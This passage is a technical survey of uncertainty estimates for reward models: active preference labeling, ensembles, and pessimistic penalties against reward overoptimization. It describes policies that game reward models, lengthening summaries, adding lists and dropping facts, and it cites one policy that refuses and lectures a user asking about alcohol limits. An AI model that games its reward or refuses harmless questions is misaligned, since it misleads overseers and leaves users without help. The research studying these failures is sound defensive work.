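An overestimate of uncertainty uses up extra labels until it shrinks. *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues, 2018) shows how wasteful an overestimate can be with an example from reinforcement learning, where many algorithms add a bonus to an action's estimated value when that estimate is uncertain.

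An agent has two actions. The first gives a single random reward with variance σ². The second leads through a chain of H states, each with an independent random reward of variance σ²/H, so the total reward also has variance σ². After the agent has tried each action n times, it is equally uncertain about their average values:

- Action 1: variance = σ²/n
- Action 2: variance = H × σ²/(Hn) = σ²/n

Many algorithms instead calculate a bonus for each state in proportion to the standard deviation there, and add up the bonuses along the way:

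- Action 1: bonus = σ/√n
- Action 2: bonus = H × σ/√(Hn) = √H × σ/√n

The variances of independent errors add, but their standard deviations do not, so with 10 states in the chain, the second action's bonus is 3.2 times too large. To make the two bonuses equal, the agent would have to take the second action 10 times as often as the first.

O'Donoghue and colleagues simulated this case with an average reward of 1 for the first action and 0 for the second. Over 500 runs, an agent that added up bonuses took much longer to find the better action than one that added up variances. The first agent also maximized value plus bonus, while the second used Thompson sampling. The example still shows how adding up correct estimates for each state can give a wrong estimate for the whole chain.

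The widest-interval rule has a similar problem with preferences, because it adds the two scores' uncertainties. This overstates the margin's uncertainty by a factor of √2 if the two errors are independent and equally large, and by more if they are partly shared.

Rules that do not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty waste labels on noisy comparisons. A rule based on the entropy of the predicted choice gives the two explanations of why the sky is blue the highest possible value, however many labels it has already collected, while the variance rule gives them a value of 0.

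Even an accurate estimate can direct labels to the wrong pairs if the goal is only to learn which response is better. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* makes this point with confidence intervals for margins. If one margin is 5 ± 2 and another is 0.5 ± 1, the first interval is wider, but only the second includes 0. The paper therefore selects the pair with the largest

remaining uncertainty = half-width of the interval − |estimated margin|,

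which is −3 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second.

The paper compares this rule with one that uses only width, in a problem with d features. Each pair tests one feature, and every feature has a weight of 1 except the last, whose weight is a small number ε. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the width rule needs d/ε² labels to learn the sign of every weight, while the new rule needs d + 1/ε². With 100 features and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200. The width rule needs more because it measures all 100 weights precisely enough to find the sign of the smallest, although a few labels would be enough for each of the other 99.

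### What a wide spread selects

Querying the highest- and lowest-scored responses leads more directly to labeling pairs whose outcome is already clear. If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5, the expected gap between the highest and lowest of 16 scores is 5.3. For a gap of that size, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 99.5% of people will choose the highest-scored response. If the reward model is well calibrated, nearly all of these labels will confirm what it already predicts.

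The remaining label could be valuable, and Muldrew and colleagues chose large margins in the hope of finding errors, but the width of the spread can't be used to locate them.

Shen and colleagues compare these pairs to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's ability. Their Fisher information formula also gives the best margin in the simple case where two responses differ in only one feature with a weight of 1, so the margin equals the difference in that feature.

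| Difference and margin | Predicted choice | p(1 − p) | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | 0.02 |

The information peaks at a margin of about 2.4. But a reward model has many features, so the labels also need to cover them all. Shen and colleagues recommend D-optimal design, which scores a whole batch of comparisons by the determinant of

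Σ p(1 − p) u uᵀ,

where u is the difference between the two responses' features. Suppose there are two features, and the first comparison in a batch provides 0.44 units of information about the first feature. Adding an identical comparison gives a determinant of 0.88 × 0 = 0, because the batch still contains no information about the second feature. Adding one that provides only 0.20 units about the second feature gives 0.44 × 0.20 = 0.088. The rule therefore prefers the less informative comparison because it covers something new. A variant includes the information from earlier batches, so that it does not ask about the same features again.

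In their experiments, each round had about 20,000 candidate comparisons from 500 prompts, and a rule selected 125 to 1,000 of them to label. They then tested how well the reward model ranked 500 new responses to each test prompt, and how good its top choice was. The reward model needed fewer labels with the two D-optimal rules than with the alternatives, and its results varied less between runs. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining also helped.

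The method depends on good features. Shen and colleagues trained a small network on fixed embeddings from a language model, so the rule cannot select for a distinction that those embeddings do not represent.

Differences in wording are also an unreliable guide to which comparisons are informative. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) tested two ways of choosing prompts for comparing language models. One favored prompts where the predicted preference was close to even, and the other favored prompts where the models' answers shared the least text. Both consistently did worse than choosing prompts uniformly at random. The paper aimed to rank language models, so the result may not carry over to training a reward model.

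### Efficient exploration with a 9-billion-parameter model

The most advanced algorithm in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari et al., Google DeepMind, March 2026) trains the policy on pairs with large score gaps but chooses queries by ensemble disagreement.

The policy was a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. A much larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, simulated the annotators. It scored both responses, converted the margin into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and drew a choice at random. The team had 200,000 training prompts and asked for one choice per prompt, in batches of 64. They compared four algorithms:

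| Algorithm | Source of responses | Pair to label | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Starting policy | Random | Reward model, then policy, after collecting all labels |
| Periodic RLHF | Policy from the last retraining | Random | Both models retrained after every 25,600 labels |
| Online RLHF | Current policy | Random two of 16 | Both models adjusted after every 64 labels |
| Information-directed exploration | Current policy | Highest variance among 16 | As in online RLHF, plus the ensemble |

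The ensemble is the epistemic neural network described earlier, with 100 fixed prior networks and 100 trained ones. The algorithm applies the variance rule to all 120 pairs of the 16 responses to each prompt.

Online RLHF trains the policy on the queried pair and on the highest- and lowest-scored of the 16 responses. It then samples 16 responses to each of 64 further prompts, and trains on the highest paired with the lowest and the second-highest paired with the second-lowest. It uses every pair in both orders, and adjusts the log-probability of the first response in proportion to

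p(first response preferred) − ½ + ε.

Leaving out ε, a margin of 3 gives a signal of about 0.45 for the better response and −0.45 for the worse one, while a margin of 0.1 gives about 0.025 and −0.025. Large margins are useful here because they give the policy a strong signal, whether or not the reward model is uncertain.

The small constant ε, which the team calls an affirmative nudge, slightly favors both responses. Without it, performance collapsed after a certain number of batches. A separate penalty keeps the policy close to a moving average of its earlier versions.

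Asghari and colleagues measured the win rate as the average probability, over 1,000 new prompts, that the simulator would prefer the trained policy's response to the starting policy's. With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed exploration matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000. They estimated the gains from earlier exploration methods at two to five times.

The tenfold gain over offline RLHF comes partly from the frequent updates and the nudge, which offline RLHF also lacks. The comparison with online RLHF isolates the choice of queries. The team plots both win rates but gives no figure for the uncertainty model's share of the gain. They conclude that online learning and uncertainty-guided exploration each bring "enormous gains". The experiment shows that choosing queries by variance works better than choosing them at random, but it doesn't compare variance with ranking spread,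 because none of the four algorithms queried the highest- and lowest-scored pair.

The paper also projects a 1,000-fold gain, with 1 million labels matching 1 billion for offline RLHF. This is an extrapolation from curves of the form

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^(−b),

where n is the number of labels and the team fits a and b separately for each algorithm. The offline curve has to extend to 5,000 times the number of labels in the experiment. For the gain to grow from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at 1 million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for exploration as for offline RLHF. If the ratio were 1.8, the gain at 1 million labels would be about 230. The fit therefore has to be very accurate for the projection to hold, and real annotators may also be less consistent than the simulator.

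Other researchers have found much less benefit from choosing queries. Oh and colleagues found that random selection was hard to beat in online DPO, and they suggest that responses from a capable policy are already informative enough. However, their selection rule, which uses entropy and margin, does not measure epistemic uncertainty about preferences. Gleave and Irving did use ensemble variance and saw no gain, but their models were much smaller.

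### When large gaps make better data

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tests rules for choosing which two responses to compare. For each prompt, 30 language models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters write responses, and an ensemble of 20 small heads predicts each response's score and how uncertain that score is. A rule picks two responses, a large language model judges which is better, and the ensemble trains on the result.

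The team then trained two models on each finished dataset. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model with DPO and tested it on mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general helpfulness. They also trained a new reward model and tested it on RewardBench 2.

They introduced two rules based on the delta learning hypothesis (Geng et al., 2025). According to this hypothesis, the difference in quality between two responses matters more for training than how good either one is.

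- Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) takes the best response under one random draw of the scores and the worst under another.
- DeltaUCB takes the pair with the highest upper bound on the preference probability, sigmoid(U(y) − L(y′)).

DeltaUCB is equivalent to maximizing the estimated margin plus the half-width of its interval, so it favors uncertain pairs with a large estimated margin. The rule in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* subtracts the margin from the half-width, which favors uncertain pairs that are close to a tie.

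The table shows results for prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. Scores are improvements over the starting model, and the quality gap is the average difference between the chosen and rejected responses on the judge's five-point scale.

| Selection rule | Policy, average of four tests | Reward model, RewardBench 2 | Quality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 | 0.96 |
| Widest interval | 0.016 | 0.297 | 0.51 |
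| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 | 0.27 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.312 | 2.78 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 | 2.59 |
| Small Qwen against large Qwen | 0.137 | 0.100 | 1.63 |

The widest-interval rule led to worse policies than random selection, while the two gap-seeking rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, led to far better ones. Much of their lead comes from one test of general helpfulness, AlpacaEval 2. Without it, the averages are 0.083 for DRTS, 0.067 for DeltaUCB, 0.036 for random selection and 0.016 for the widest interval. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB gave better policies than training on 60,000 random pairs.

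Double Thompson sampling did poorly here, although it had performed best in Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiments. It tends to select two excellent responses to compare, which helps a reward model find the best response but gives DPO little contrast to learn from.

A large gap can make good training data without any uncertainty because the policy and the reward model know different things. Before DPO training begins, the policy's implicit margin is 0 for every pair, so each label pushes it with a weight of 0.5. If the judge prefers the first response with probability p, the average push toward that response is

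0.5p − 0.5(1 − p) = p − 0.5.

This is the same signal that Asghari and colleagues use, apart from the nudge. The signal is 0.45 when the true margin is 3 and 0 when the responses are tied. The reward model may already predict the label with 95% confidence, but the policy has not yet learned to prefer the better response. Melikidze and colleagues also describe large gaps as a less noisy training signal.

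The reward model benchmark shows a different pattern because a reward model also has to rank responses of similar quality and recognize many kinds of mistakes, which requires varied comparisons. In the last row of the table, every pair compares an answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 32-billion-parameter version, and the larger model's answer always counts as better. These pairs produced the best policy but by far the worst reward model. A reward model could fit such data by learning to recognize the larger model's style. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the reward model's poor result to a lack of diversity.

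On RewardBench 2, the widest-interval rule beat random selection by 0.019, 0.021 and 0.031 on three sets of prompts, but it produced worse policies on all three. These gains are small, since Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 as insignificant. The direction of the gains is still what we would expect if uncertain pairs are more useful for training a reward model than for training a policy.

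DRTS and DeltaUCB have the highest reward model scores in the table, but their lead may not be reliable. When the team repeated the selection with five random seeds, the two rules averaged 0.277 and 0.282 on RewardBench 2, about the same as random selection's single result. Their policy scores held up better, at 0.114 and 0.101.

Poor uncertainty estimates may also have hurt the widest-interval rule. It adds the uncertainties of the two scores, and it often chose responses from small, older models, whose quality was erratic. Its selections averaged 3.4 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.0 for random selection. The comparison did not include the variance rule that Asghari and colleagues used, which works directly with the preference probability instead of adding the two uncertainties.

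## Can uncertainty estimates prevent reward overoptimization?

Pessimism, a common defense against overoptimization, lowers the scores of uncertain responses because nobody checks most of the scores that developers use for best-of-n sampling or policy training. Exploration instead favors responses with uncertain scores because annotators will then check them. Pessimism has delayed overoptimization in several experiments and stopped it in a few. But it needs a separate uncertainty estimate for each response, and that estimate has to be high where the reward model is wrong.

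### How the true reward rises and then falls

In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons between a policy's responses, marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked its proxy and gold scores.

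The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy. The gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n sampling: gain = d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b ln d)

The team fitted a and b separately for each proxy. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, for example, best-of-n sampling gains the most at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples. The team chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 samples, and the formula then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. Training proxies on more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance.

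Random noise alone would not make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy's score equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Then each extra point of proxy score raises the expected true reward by

variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise).

If the two variances are equal, the true reward rises by half a point for each point of proxy score, no matter how hard we optimize. A falling gold score means the errors follow some other pattern, such as a few responses with very large errors. Pessimism also depends on errors of different sizes, because if every response were equally uncertain, a penalty would lower all the scores by the same amount and leave their ranking unchanged.

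The standard safeguard in reinforcement learning is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had the same effect as stopping early, since the policy's gold score at a given distance was no higher with the penalty than without it. An uncertainty penalty is more selective because it can let the policy move far wherever the reward model's scores are reliable.

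### Three ways to combine an ensemble's scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three rules for turning an ensemble's scores for a response into one:

- **Mean:** the average score.
- **Worst member:** the lowest score.
- **Variance penalty:** the average score minus λ times the variance across members.

The worst-member rule works only if the members' scores are comparable. If one member scores every response to a prompt 10 points lower than the other members do, the lowest score always comes from that member, and the ensemble works like a single reward model. *Helping or Herding?* therefore trains its reward models with the centering penalty that *RewardUQ* also uses.

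In June 2026, Hahami and colleagues derived all three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who replaces the ensemble's distribution of scores for a response with a worse one. The adversary pays a cost of β times the KL divergence between the two distributions. The worst average score the adversary can achieve, after adding this cost, is

pessimistic score = −β ln(average of e^(−r/β) across members).

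When β is very large, changing the distribution costs too much, and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches 0, the adversary can put all the weight on the worst member. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula gives exactly

mean − variance / (2β),

which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

The normal approximation can fail badly for small β. Suppose eight of ten members score a response 5 and the other two score it 0. The mean and variance are both 4.

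| β | Exact pessimistic score | Mean − variance / (2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.78 | 3.80 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | −4.00 |

In the last row, the approximation is 4 points below the lowest score that any member gave.

Hahami and colleagues suggest using the coefficient of the KL penalty as β, so that developers don't have to tune λ. This can make λ very large. A KL coefficient of 0.01, which Coste and colleagues used in some runs, would make λ equal to 50, but they set λ to 0.1 in one of these experiments. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that β and the KL coefficient have different roles and need not be equal. They note that a tuned λ may compensate for poorly calibrated variances, whereas the formula requires accurate ones.

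The case for penalizing uncertainty also depends on assuming an adversary. Without an adversary, a similar Bayesian derivation gives mean + variance / (2β), which adds a bonus for uncertainty. The penalty is therefore a choice to guard against the worst case.

### Why ranking spread cancels out

Ranking spread is one number per prompt. If s(x) is the spread, a penalty changes each score from r_i to r_i − λs(x). The order of the scores stays the same, so best-of-n sampling returns the same response as before. In GRPO, the group's mean falls by the same amount as each score:

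(r_i − λs(x)) − (mean − λs(x)) = r_i − mean.

The standard deviation does not change either, so every advantage stays the same.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty gives the same result. Its ideal policy gives each response a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(score/β).

Subtracting λs(x) multiplies this quantity by the same factor for every response to the prompt, so the factor cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1.

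A developer could still use spread to down-weight or skip a whole prompt in training, but this also discards the reliable scores for that prompt. UARM avoids this because its intervals differ between responses.

### How accurate the variances must be

Suppose a reward model ensemble scores three responses, and λ is 0.5. Response A is impressive but unusual, B is good and familiar, and C is bland. The table shows their penalized scores when the variances are correct, a quarter of the correct size, or 20 times too large.

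| Response | Mean | Correct variance | Score, correct variance | Score, variance ÷ 4 | Score, variance × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 3.00 | **4.50** | −35.00 |
| B | 4 | 0.25 | **3.88** | 3.97 | 1.50 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | **2.00** |

B wins when the variances are correct. If they are too small, the penalty is too weak to keep A from winning, and if they are too large, the bland response wins. A penalty based on the range of the mean scores would subtract the same 1.5 from all three responses, so A would win.

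B wins as long as the estimated variances are between 0.53 and 16 times their correct values. Underestimates are therefore the greater danger in this example, and they are common. With five ensemble members and normally distributed scores, the estimated variance for A is low enough to make A win about 31% of the time, even if everything else is correct. Shared errors lower the estimates further. If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.75, the expected variance across members is a quarter of each member's error variance.

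Developers can correct variances that are all off by the same factor by changing λ, since halving every variance has the same effect as halving λ. But no choice of λ can correct variances that are too small for some responses and accurate for others.

### The ensemble experiments of 2023

Coste and colleagues adapted the gold-model setup to test the three rules. A 7-billion-parameter reward model labeled pairs of responses from a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy. In one version, the team mislabeled 25% of the pairs to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds.

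Most of the results come from reward models with 44 million parameters. With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 responses, the ensembles raised the final gold score over that of the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The worst-member rule and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization, while the mean did overoptimize when the labels were noisy. This suggests that disagreement between members contained useful information.

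In reinforcement learning, the two pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. With noisy labels, the variance across ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on the mean reward, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. The policy had therefore learned to avoid responses on which the members disagreed. Increasing the ensemble from four members to five made little difference.

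In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained one shared network with three heads and used the lowest of the three scores. This protected against overoptimization about as well as three separate reward models, with less memory. However, the gold model came from the same OPT family as the other models, so it may have shared some of their mistakes.

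*Helping or Herding?* reached a less optimistic conclusion with data from human annotators. The team pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. From these they built two kinds of five-member ensemble:

- A *pretrain ensemble*, whose members come from different pretrained models.
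- A *finetune ensemble*, whose members share one pretrained model.

The reward models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two reward models trained from different pretrained models scored the same 16 responses, the top-scoring response differed more than half the time.

The team then tested best-of-n sampling on summaries of Reddit posts. With 3-billion-parameter reward models and the mean rule, the chosen summaries beat those of the starting policy at the following rates, according to a larger reward model:

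| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Finetune ensemble | 87.3% |
| Pretrain ensemble | 90.0% |

The mean usually did about as well as the more pessimistic rules. Averaging can remove independent errors without estimating uncertainty. Much of the gain in these experiments therefore probably came from more accurate scores rather than from avoiding uncertain responses. Coste and colleagues' results with noisy labels are stronger evidence for the uncertainty penalty itself.

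Even the pretrain ensembles did not prevent the policy from exploiting errors that all members shared. After training for helpfulness, about half the responses contained lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the policy trained on summary quality. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed many of their numbers, since a summary with fewer claims contains fewer mistakes.

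The team suggests that training moves the policy into areas far from the preference data, where all the reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same way. They expect the same weakness in other methods that ignore distance from the training data, including dropout and epistemic neural networks.

The difference from Coste and colleagues' results may also come from the labels. In a gold-model experiment, the labels follow the gold model's preferences apart from random noise. Human annotators may have consistent biases, which every ensemble member learns. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that growing an ensemble whose members share a bias leads to the policy that is best under the biased average score.

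### What search does to shared errors

In August 2026, Afrin and Shihab calculated how much a shared error matters when someone searches for the highest score. Let v be the variance of the error in the ensemble's mean score. If the errors are approximately normal and average 0 for each prompt, the winner among n responses has an expected overestimate of at most

√(2v ln n).

The table applies this formula to evaluators whose errors each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.4.

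| Evaluators | v | Limit for 16 responses | Limit for 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 0.41 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

Going from one evaluator to five helps much more than going from five to 100. The limit is also higher for five evaluators and 1,000 responses than for one evaluator and 16 responses, so sampling more responses can cancel the benefit of an ensemble.

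Afrin and Shihab tested five evaluators on grade-school math problems. They had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, then used different rules to choose one answer per problem. Only 41% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32.

| Rule | Correct choices out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single evaluator | 9 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Worst member | 13 |
| Mean with uncertainty penalty | 13 |
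| Weights based on error correlations | 13 |

The pessimistic rules beat the mean by one problem, which could easily be chance, but the test was too small to rule out a moderate benefit from pessimism. Averaging all five evaluators improved on single evaluators by an average of 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8).

They also tried to calculate a guaranteed limit on the overestimate from outside evidence. With 80 pairs of answers, the limit was too loose to be informative, and they estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs.

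All these penalties assume that the expected size of the reward error stays below a limit that rises with the estimated uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* makes this assumption explicit. The earlier example of invented citations violates it because the error is large but the ensemble members agree, so a penalty has almost no effect.

### Penalizing overlap between scores

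Sun and colleagues used their Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model, PURM, to penalize uncertain responses during reinforcement learning. They gave each response the reward

mean score − λ × average overlap with the score distributions of up to 10,000 earlier responses.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on half of their preference data and a second reward model on the other half. The second model stood in for the true reward. The policy, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained for about 3,500 steps.

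With a standard reward model, the true reward began to fall after about 1,500 steps. An ensemble of five reward models delayed the fall slightly. PURM delayed it until about step 3,000 and reached the highest true reward. At the end of training, when a user asked how much alcohol they could drink per day, the policy trained with the standard reward model refused and lectured the user, while the policy trained with PURM discussed recommended limits.

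As in the three-response example, the results depended on the strength of the penalty, λ. PURM worked well with λ = 10. With λ = 0 it was only slightly better than the standard reward model, and with λ = 100 the policy failed to learn a stable strategy.

PURM measures uncertainty by how much a response's score distribution overlaps with those of earlier responses, so a response with a wildly inflated score could avoid the penalty because its score is so far from the others. Suppose earlier responses all have a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With the same standard deviation, a new response with a mean score of 1 has an overlap of 0.88, while one with a mean score of 6 has an overlap of 0.01. With λ = 10, the first loses 8.8 points and the second loses 0.1. In the experiment, the overlaps were roughly 0.04 to 0.14, so the penalties were only about 0.4 to 1.4 points.

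The second reward model may also share the first one's biases, since both learned from the same kinds of data. *Helping or Herding?* detected less overoptimization using a judge trained on the same preferences as the reward models than using a separate language model.

### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

If reward models can agree on a wrong score, a penalty might do better to measure how unusual a response is. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, developed such a method for best-of-n sampling. It has three steps:

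1. Collect ordinary responses from the policy, without any labels.
2. Train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features for those responses.
3. For each new response, subtract λ times the squared prediction error from its score.

The small network should predict well on familiar responses and poorly on unfamiliar ones. Yu and colleagues trained it on responses to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They then tested it on new GSM8K problems, harder mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. The policy was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows the accuracy of the chosen answers.

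| Test | Reward score, best n | Reward score, n = 512 | Penalty only, n = 512 | Score and penalty, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

The penalty greatly reduced the damage from a large search. In one case, the reward model ranked a long but wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, a short, correct answer rose from 976th to first.

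However, choosing the most familiar response without using the reward model beat the reward model alone on all three tests at n = 512. On the two harder tests, it also beat the combination of the two. The penalty may therefore work largely by favoring typical, correctly formatted answers. Yu and colleagues note that the wrong answer in their example did not follow the required format. The method is useful on these tasks, but its success is weak evidence that the prediction error measures the reward model's uncertainty. On a task that rewards originality, the same penalty could rule out the best response.

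The choice of features mattered. When the small network learned to predict a random network's features instead of the reward model's, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. Larger networks predicted the reward model's features with about half the error of the smaller ones but gave slightly worse results, because they also predicted the features of unfamiliar responses well.

### Limiting the search

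Another form of pessimism needs no uncertainty estimate for individual responses. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n sampling overoptimizes when n is too large, because a reward model that is accurate on average can still make serious errors on rare responses.

Suppose one response in 1,000 is poor but gets the highest possible score, and the reward model scores the other 999 correctly. Best-of-n sampling picks a poor response about 1% of the time with 10 samples, 63% with 1,000 and 99% with 5,000.

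The InferenceTimePessimism algorithm randomly accepts or rejects samples to limit how far the chosen responses can move from the policy's own distribution. A setting controls how strict this limit is. Once n is large enough, further samples stop raising the reward model's score, and accuracy does not fall. This guarantee is provably the best possible given only the reward model's average squared error and how well the policy covers good responses. Yu and colleagues reply that the method is too conservative because it treats all unusual responses alike, including the good ones.

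Reward errors on rare responses may matter less in policy training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that a wrong reward has a negligible effect on policy gradient training, even with exact gradients, if the starting policy almost never writes the response. The gradient that would make the response more likely is tiny while the response is rare. A penalty on such responses is therefore more useful in a large best-of-n search than in policy gradient training.

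The right limit on the search also depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues (September 2026) proved a bound for a simplified model in which the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed:

gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and in this model they provide no information about any other responses. Searching further can therefore raise the reward model's score without raising the true reward.

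If p is 0.001, for example, 300,000 comparisons support a KL divergence of about 6.4, or best-of-n sampling with about 1,600 samples. Ten times as many comparisons would support about ten times as many samples but raise the limit on the gain by only 17%. The square-root and logarithm pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the team's tests, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons.

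This gives developers one limit for all prompts, although some topics have far more training data than others. A limit for each prompt would be better, and setting it requires only a single number per prompt. Ranking spread could in principle be that number, but only if it identified the prompts with too little training data. If a wide spread came from real differences in quality instead, using fewer samples on those prompts would restrict best-of-n sampling where it could improve responses the most.
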